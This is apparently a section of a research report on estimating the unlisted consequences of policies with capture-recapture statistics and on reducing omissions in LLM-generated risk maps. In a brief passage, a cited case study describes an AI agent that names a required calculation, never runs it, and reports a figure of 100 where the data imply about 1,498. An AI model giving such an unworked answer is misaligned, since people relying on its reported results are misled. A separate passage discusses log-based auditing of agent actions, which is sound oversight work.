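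### More than two lists

With many lists, one can use the items that appear only once or twice. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, describe the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

$$S_{\text{est}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

$S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of species observed, $f_1$ is the number seen exactly once, and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If many species turned up once and few turned up twice, many others are probably still unseen.

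Chao1 is meant for counts of individuals, such as 14 moths of one species, but a list of consequences either contains an item or doesn't. For data like this, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) recommends a version called Chao2, which multiplies the last term by $(T-1)/T$, where $T$ is the number of lists.

Suppose the city has one list each from the agents, a workshop, complaint records, past assessments and affected groups. Together the five lists contain 90 different consequences, of which 40 are on exactly one list and 20 on exactly two. Chao1 gives an estimated total of 90 + 40²/(2 × 20) = 130. Chao2, the better choice here, gives 90 + 0.8 × 40²/(2 × 20) = 122, with a 95% interval of 104 to 161.

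Both estimates are lower bounds, and the reasoning behind Chao2 shows why:

1. On average, each list contributed 8 consequences that no other list had (40/5), so a sixth list of a similar kind should add about 8 new ones.
2. The data also show how hard the rarely listed consequences are to find. A consequence that is on exactly one list has about a 25% chance of being on the next one ($2f_2/[(T-1)f_1]$).
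3. If the unlisted consequences were equally easy to find, it would take 32 of them to produce 8 new entries (8/0.25).
4. They are probably harder to find, since five sources have already missed them. If each had only a 5% chance of being on the next list, there would have to be 160.

The estimate can therefore be far too low. The imaginary griefbot has 200 consequences, and 30 runs found about 122 of them. Chao2 would estimate the total at about 124.

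Chao and Colwell also show how to estimate the number of further lists needed. The city would need about 5 more lists to reach 90% of the estimated 122 consequences, but 32 to reach all of them. The effort rises steeply in ecology too. For seven sets of field data, Chao and colleagues calculated that finding 90% of the estimated species would take a median of 0.8 times the original effort, while finding all of them would take 2.23 times.

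### How consequence lists break the assumptions

The two-list formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an item no more or less likely to be on the other. Repeated runs of one model clearly violate this, and a workshop could too if its participants asked ChatGPT for ideas beforehand. The lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too small. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* points out that severe cases are more likely to be reported, and that when two registers tend to contain the same cases, reporting looks more complete than it is.

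Dependence can also make the estimate too high. When the specialists added six risks to the agents' 32 for the griefbot, they were trying not to repeat any of them, so the overlap is zero by design. Chapman's formula then gives a meaningless total of 230.

The formula also assumes that every consequence has the same chance of being listed. In practice, almost everyone thinks of lost fare income and hardly anyone thinks of missed hospital appointments. Suppose free buses have 50 obvious consequences and 100 obscure ones:

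| | Obvious (50) | Obscure (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents list | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Workshop lists | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| On both lists | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The agents and the workshop worked independently, and within each column their overlap is what chance would produce. But the combined lists give an estimate of 85 consequences when there are really 150, so the 69 they found look like 81% of the total but are actually 46%. Chao2 is less sensitive to this problem because it is accurate as long as the rarely listed and unlisted consequences are about equally hard to find, however easy the obvious ones are.

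One must also be able to tell whether two entries are the same, which is easy for tagged fish but difficult for ideas. In the best-known attempt to count ideas this way, *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) collected 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from students in five courses, including working professionals. The students worked separately and usually submitted five ideas each. Raters then marked which ideas were identical or similar. From the amount of repetition, Kornish and Ulrich estimated that groups like these could produce between 1,103 and 2,735 different ideas, depending on the course. These figures assume that every idea is equally likely to be suggested. Dropping that assumption raised all five estimates.

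For one set of 290 ideas for student products, the answer depended heavily on how finely they divided the ideas:

| What counts as one item | Found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| A specific need, such as carrying small items while travelling | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| A category, such as travel | 88 | 103 | 85% |

Even the definition of "identical" changed the estimate a lot. Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as one if at least 70% of the raters who saw both called them identical. Lowering that threshold to 50% reduces the number of different ideas in the set from 271 to 252, and the total estimated by their basic equation from 2,115 to about 1,000.

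The bus lists have the same problem. If the agents and the workshop share 12 consequences under the strict matching rule and another 6 are partial matches, counting the partial matches lowers the estimate from 144 to 99.

Wrong entries also distort the result. An invented effect, such as the collapse of the bicycle industry, will usually be on only one list, and such entries raise the estimate of how many consequences remain undiscovered. If 10 of the 40 consequences found on exactly one of the city's five lists are implausible, removing them lowers the Chao2 estimate from 122 to 98. The auditor should therefore check the entries before counting them. All the sources also have to consider the same change over the same period. If the agents map free buses for everyone and the workshop discusses free buses for pensioners, their lists will overlap little because the policies differ, even if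 neither list omits much.

No estimator can count a consequence that none of the sources could ever produce, because it adds nothing to the overlap or to the number of items seen once or twice. None of the lists in the futures wheel experiment mentions data centres' electricity, so any estimate from them would be the same whether that electricity was negligible or enormous. Kornish and Ulrich therefore limit their totals to what an unlimited number of "comparable idea generators" would come up with, so schoolchildren asked to invent surgical instruments would have a different total from surgeons.

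### Software faults and model output

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on a task closer to auditing a map of consequences. Several inspectors separately look for faults in the same document, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults remain. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most studies evaluating the method recommend a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. It also found too little experience of using the method in practice.

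The estimates tend to be too low here as well. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. A city with one map and one workshop has only two lists. Human inspectors presumably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, so estimates from repeated runs of one model may well be worse.

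Researchers have recently applied related estimators to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but hasn't written, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings its answers to a question could have. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has not yet found. They say the estimate covers what their own sampling process has missed so far, "not what no sampling process could ever find". None of these studies estimates the missing consequences of a product or policy.

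*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes the most informative test for an auditor, one in which the true number of actions was known. A language model agent worked through queues of tickets while three logs recorded its actions. Theodoro then deleted log entries at random and estimated the number of actions from the remaining entries. When records were matched by an exact identifier, the 95% intervals contained the true number in about 95% of trials. Matching records by what the action did reduced this to 40% in one of the two settings.

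In another test, actions that one log couldn't record were also a fifth more likely than others to be missing from the remaining logs. The intervals then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, and they were barely wider than before. Obscure consequences could easily follow the same pattern, since a consequence that is hard to find through one source is often hard to find through the others too.

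It also helps to check that an agent has done the calculation. In a case study in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had to use capture–recapture to estimate how many valuable documents a source held. It named the method but never ran it, and answered 100. A proper sample contained 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice, so the Chao1 estimator gives about 1,498 in total.

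### When to stop, and what to report

Chao and colleagues' strictest rule is to continue until every item has appeared at least twice. This is rarely practical for consequence maps, because new rare entries keep appearing while one waits for the old ones to recur. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses a looser rule for categories of software weakness. The Chao1 estimate of unseen categories must be below one, and Good–Turing coverage must exceed 95%. Good–Turing coverage estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a category already seen. It equals $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations.

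Coverage differs from the share of consequences found, though the two are easy to confuse. After 30 runs, the imaginary griefbot's list would have coverage above 99% but would still be missing more than a third of the consequences.

An auditor therefore needs separate rules for when to stop rerunning a prompt and when to stop trying new kinds of sources. The auditor can stop rerunning a prompt once the next run would probably add less than one plausible new consequence, which can be estimated by dividing the number of consequences that appeared in exactly one run by the number of runs. For the griefbot, this estimate would drop below one after about 16 runs. The auditor should then consult a different kind of source, such as hospital staff or night-shift workers, and stop when two new kinds in a row add nothing that would change the decision. Nobody has tested this procedure on consequence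 maps, and the number two is arbitrary, but it keeps the auditor from ending the search just because a model repeats itself.

If a sixth source would cost €4,000 and add about 8 consequences, the city would pay about €500 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences are, but the estimators count them all equally, whether the missing item is a cause of heart disease or of noise at one bus stop.

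When two lists share few items or none, only the interval is worth reporting. *The incidence of construction site injuries to women in Delhi* gives an extreme example. One source listed five deaths and another listed two, and no death appeared on both lists. Chapman's formula gives a total of 17 deaths, with a 95% interval of 7 to 662.

The city could report the results from the agents and the workshop this way: "We found 78 consequences under the strict matching rule. From the overlap between our two lists, we estimate a total of about 144 (95% interval 93 to 196), or about 99 if we count partial matches. These estimates assume that the two lists were independent and that all consequences were equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the true number is probably higher. We did not consult night-shift workers or hospital staff."

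## Which changes to prompts, agents and human involvement reduce the omissions?

Most tests of ways to reduce omissions only count ideas or measure their variety, and many use product ideas or short essays instead of consequences. Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They redesigned the group of agents, compared the risks it identified with those identified by AI practitioners, and then gave its output to teams filling in a futures wheel.

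### Agents that recruit more agents

The system starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A language model plays each role and names others who influence the product or are affected by it. The system merges near-duplicate roles, adds the rest, and asks the new roles the same question until no more appear or it reaches a limit. For a companion chatbot, the added roles included a parent, a clinical pharmacist and a mental health researcher. For free buses, an agent playing a transit manager might name the drivers, and an agent playing a driver might name the nurses who take the last bus home.

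The system then turns these recommendations into links between the agents. Each agent writes risks, and in the next round it receives the risks of the agents that link to it, whereas agents in the six-agent pipeline never saw one another's entries. The system drops weak links, removes circular ones, and keeps a pattern resembling a small-world network, in which most links join roles within a cluster and a few connect distant clusters. Clinicians, for example, can develop a clinical risk among themselves before it reaches the engineers.

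Finally, the system ranks the risks by who raised them. In the version that Zhou and colleagues recommend for finding novel risks, a role's weight is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the role lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose three transit roles all know each other, three hospital roles all know each other, and only the person who writes the hospital's shift timetable knows all six. The shortest path between any transit role and any hospital role runs through the timetable writer, who scores 9 because there are nine such pairs. Everyone else scores 0. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of the roles that raised it, so if the timetable writer raised "nurses can't get home", it would outrank "the agency loses fares" even if all three transit roles had raised the fares risk.

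The ranking adds no risks to the list. It only affects which ones survive when someone reads just the top.

### What the novelty scores measure

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a companion chatbot. Quality in this table combines plausibility, likelihood, uniqueness, usability and severity, and both scores are out of 5. The last five systems all recruit or fix their roles in different ways:

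| System | Ranking by | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one prompt | – | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents without a designed network | – | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | Betweenness | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | Betweenness | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Random network, roles recruited from five | Betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, roles recruited from five | Betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |
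| Small-world network, roles recruited from five | Number of links | 4.05 | 3.18 |

The recommended version scored 1.16 points higher on novelty than the single model and 0.50 points higher than the agents without a network. Raters originally scored novelty from 1 to 3, so if the researchers stretched that scale evenly, the gains were about 0.6 and 0.25 points on the original scale.

Most of the gain in novelty came from letting agents recruit others. With five fixed roles, the small-world network's output was barely more novel than a single model's, and recruiting added 1.12 points. Replacing a random network with a small-world one added only 0.26. A team with a day to improve its agents should therefore add recruiting before changing the network.

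Some of the advantage may also come from extra attempts, because the network ran many agents over several rounds while the single model answered one prompt. It would have been fairer to compare the network with an equal number of pooled answers from the single model. Zhou and colleagues don't name the model they used, so it is unclear how the results relate to the models of late 2026.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers evaluated the systems using only the 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks that matched some system's output. The novelty scores therefore appear to cover only risks that people had already thought of. If so, finding a risk that all 45 practitioners had missed could not have improved a system's score.

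In one example that supports this reading, the agent playing a parent got the top novelty rating for the risk that users become unhealthily reliant on the chatbot. But the practitioners had also listed social alienation from overreliance, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research describes the harm. A high rating here means that raters found a risk imaginative, not necessarily that others had missed it.

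### What happened to the other 136 risks

The 108 matches are 44% of the practitioners' list. None of the systems produced a match for the other 136 risks. The 44% combines matches from all the systems, so no single system can have matched more than that, which suggests that even the best design had low recall.

But the researchers matched the lists in order to transfer ratings, and several of their choices make 44% a poor estimate of recall. Their search for the five closest outputs may have missed some matches. The systems also produced ranked lists, so an agent may have raised a risk that ranked below the cutoff. No one removed weak entries from the practitioners' list before the matching, such as "difficulties in legislating effectively", which is hardly a consequence of a chatbot.

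Zhou and colleagues don't report what kinds of risk the 136 were. If most were vague or duplicated each other, the systems did better than the 44% figure suggests. If many were about, for example, people who never use a chatbot, they would point to a type of consequence the systems may be overlooking. Sorting the risks by kind would take about a day and would be more useful for finding omissions than measuring novelty more precisely.

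### Eleven teams and two reports

The same paper describes a trial with 40 people, mostly young, non-Western and frequent users of chatbots. They formed 11 teams of three or four, and each team read a short report on a companion chatbot before filling in a futures wheel. Five control teams got a report with risks from the practitioners. Six treatment teams got one with the same number of risks from the agent network. These are the average numbers of risks that each team then wrote:

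| | Practitioners' report | Agents' report |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third order | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI system safety failures | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

All the extra risks were in the second and third rings. Control teams wrote as many risks in those rings as in the first, as if they had extended each first order risk into a single chain. Treatment teams branched more at the second ring.

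The six treatment teams wrote about 12 more third order risks than they would have at the control teams' rate, though, and a single prolific team could have written that many. Zhou and colleagues call some of the differences significant but report no statistical test. The 11 team totals would be enough for one, which would count how many of the 462 ways to divide the teams into groups of five and six give a gap at least as large as the one observed.

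The study also measured only breadth, by counting the teams' risks. Nobody rated them for plausibility or compared them with a reference list, so some of the additional third order risks may be filler.

According to the abstract, treatment teams found more environmental risks, but that category also covers jobs, inequality and competition, so the 3.2 extra risks per team could all be about jobs. None of the 40 risks printed in the two reports mentions energy, waste or pollution. The trial therefore doesn't show that recruited agents supply the missing environmental consequences.

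The reports may explain several of the differences between categories. The practitioners' report mentions data breaches and privacy, while the agents' report mentions neither, and control teams wrote more about privacy. Only the agents' report mentions staff losing their jobs. It also has ten technical risks to the practitioners' six, including a chatbot that crashes under heavy use or misses signs of a crisis, and treatment teams wrote far more about system failures. This looks like anchoring, in which people's ideas stay close to what they have just read. Anchoring doesn't explain every category, since the practitioners' report had more risks about human interaction and treatment teams still wrote more of them.

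Wording may matter too. A team can easily extend "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly" by asking what happens to the patient, but "Crowd thinking" is harder to extend. Testing a version of the practitioners' report that presents the same risks in the agents' style would separate the two explanations.

Finally, every team read a report, so the trial can't show whether the agents' list helped teams, the practitioners' list hindered them, or both. Comparing both groups with a third that had no report would have distinguished these explanations.

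### Other remedies

Other proposals address different gaps, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect:

| Remedy | Gap it could fill | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each category by name | An empty category | GPT-4 wrote about half of the absent harms once named | Filler |
| Ordinary personas, then list and revise | The same few ideas in every run | More varied product ideas | Varied entries may be wrong |
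| Supply technical or environmental documents | Facts the model doesn't bring up | None on consequence maps | Someone must know what to supply |
| Mix different models | Omissions that only one model makes | None on consequence maps | Higher bills, shared omissions |
| Start from real cases | Missing people and mechanisms | None on consequence maps | Interviews, and few diffuse effects |
| Have people list first | Ideas lost to anchoring | Less overlap with the model in a writing task | Time |

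### Asking for what is missing

Naming a category is the simplest remedy, because it only tells the model which kind of consequence to consider. It worked for about half of the harms that GPT-4 had left out of its stories about AI and the news.

Requiring each agent to list a set number of effects produces more filler as the number of agents grows. If six agents must each write three environmental effects of a soft toy, the map gets 18 entries. The toy may have only four or five environmental effects worth knowing, such as waste from its batteries and packaging, so most of the 18 will be repetitions or inventions. Letting the agents answer "none" would help, as would requiring them to give a mechanism for each effect.

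An auditor can also estimate the amount of filler by adding a decoy category. For free buses, the decoy could be coastal erosion, which they presumably don't affect. If the agents still write three confident entries about it, their entries in the thinner categories deserve less trust.

Prompts that push a model away from its usual answers without suggesting a direction seem weaker. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested short prompts of this kind, including some with surprising or negatively framed keywords. The prompts helped somewhat, especially with the most unconventional ideas, but the models still converged on familiar solutions.

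Deng and colleagues got better results with a more elaborate version, in which the model first wrote short titles for its ideas, then revised the titles to differ more, and only then wrote the ideas out. Short titles leave less text to influence the next idea, and the revision step explicitly directs the model away from the theme it tends to repeat. When combined with personas of randomly chosen ordinary people, this method produced more varied fitness products than human participants did. The main findings also held for two newer models, gpt-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not make its ideas as varied as those of the human participants.

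Agents mapping consequences could write ten short first order consequences and replace any two that affect the same people in the same way before starting on second order ones. Nobody has tested this. Consequences have to be plausible as well as different from one another, whereas fitness products only have to be different.

Random personas may also have nothing to contribute on the topic, as with an ink chemist on free buses. Recruited roles are more likely to be relevant, but they are limited to those the model generates, so a model that omits waste may never recruit anyone who handles it. Zhou and colleagues' longer starting list included environmental stakeholders. After recruiting, it scored slightly lower on novelty than the five generic roles (3.42 against 3.48), but it would be the more sensible starting point for a map that is missing environmental effects.

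### Documents, models and real cases

Agents that receive two sentences about a toy have little reason to think about its battery. A page on how the toy is made and thrown away would supply the missing first step. Govers and colleagues built a tool that could search a database of past AI incidents. Participants liked this because real cases, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, made the risks concrete. The researchers didn't measure how many additional risks the search produced.

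Giving a model documents doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. The revision of the population map drew on 28 journal articles and still left out the delay of a generation. Someone also has to suspect that batteries matter before they can supply a page about them. A standard set of documents for every product, covering materials, energy use, maintenance and disposal, would reduce that problem, but it would also mean longer prompts and more irrelevant entries.

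Mixing models would probably have done little to close the environmental gap, which all three models in the futures wheel trials shared. At the prices in those trials, replacing one of six GPT-4.1 mini agents with GPT-5 would also make a run cost about 13 times as much. Before paying for that, a city could run each model once on the same prompt to check whether any adds a kind of effect that the others lack.

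The team behind the six-agent pipeline proposed starting an agent from a real case rather than the usual broad question, such as what a toy does to society. For example, the agent receives an account of one child who tells the toy a secret, and works out who hears of it, who doesn't, and what happens if a million children do the same. This should keep the person and the mechanism in the entry.

Real cases take specialists' time. The seven specialists spent 45 to 90 minutes each and added 19 risks, or one for every 17 to 33 minutes of their combined time. A model could invent cases at almost no cost, but Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated stakeholders may be caricatures and say that nobody should submit the simulated output to auditors as stakeholder testimony. Even real cases are a poor source of diffuse effects.

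### Who should list first

The trial with 11 teams gave people a list before they began. An experiment on writing suggests the opposite order. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments to support a claim about health, such as the dangers of daytime sleepiness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could open it:

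| | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to GPT-4's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Time taken | 575 seconds | 711 seconds |

People who began alone took 24% longer. They also wrote more ideas, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Each person's own ideas were about equally varied in both groups.

The lower similarity is the clearest result (p = 0.006), but it partly follows from the study design, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. The measure also rises with the number of suggestions a person requests. Under the method Qin and colleagues describe, an idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6, and one with the same similarity to each of nine scores 0.9. People who had GPT-4 from the start may have scored higher because they requested more suggestions.

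The teams in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred this order without being told to follow it. One participant said that nobody wanted the tool "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Participants found an earlier version, which added ideas unprompted every few minutes, intrusive and patronising. With the final version, teams mostly asked for help when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant noticed that the team was then "less critical of what the tool said". So a workshop that uses the model last should also allow time to challenge its suggestions.

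Telling people to think differently after they have seen a list is probably not a substitute. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which draws on Deng and colleagues' experiments, the list-and-revise method makes a model's ideas much more varied but has essentially no effect on the variety of people's ideas.

None of this contradicts the trial with 11 teams, where both groups read a list first. Researchers could compare the two orders directly by giving some teams the agents' report at the start, others the same report after 30 minutes, and the rest no report. Until then, having people write their own list before they read the agents' report is the safer choice for an audit, because it also keeps the two lists independent enough to estimate what both have missed. But it can't supply expertise that the team lacks, and people working without AI also left out the environment.

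### A fair comparison

Any remedy that uses more prompts will find more consequences, so it should be compared with the original prompt run the same number of times. If a network of agents makes 120 calls to a model, the city should also run the original prompt 120 times, combine the results and remove duplicates. It should then check both maps of consequences against the same reference list.

Suppose the list has ten environmental effects. With the unchanged prompt, the model finds one of them, and specialists reject 15% of its new entries. When prompted by category, it finds six, and specialists reject 40%. The city could then decide whether finding five more environmental effects is worth a good deal of extra reading.
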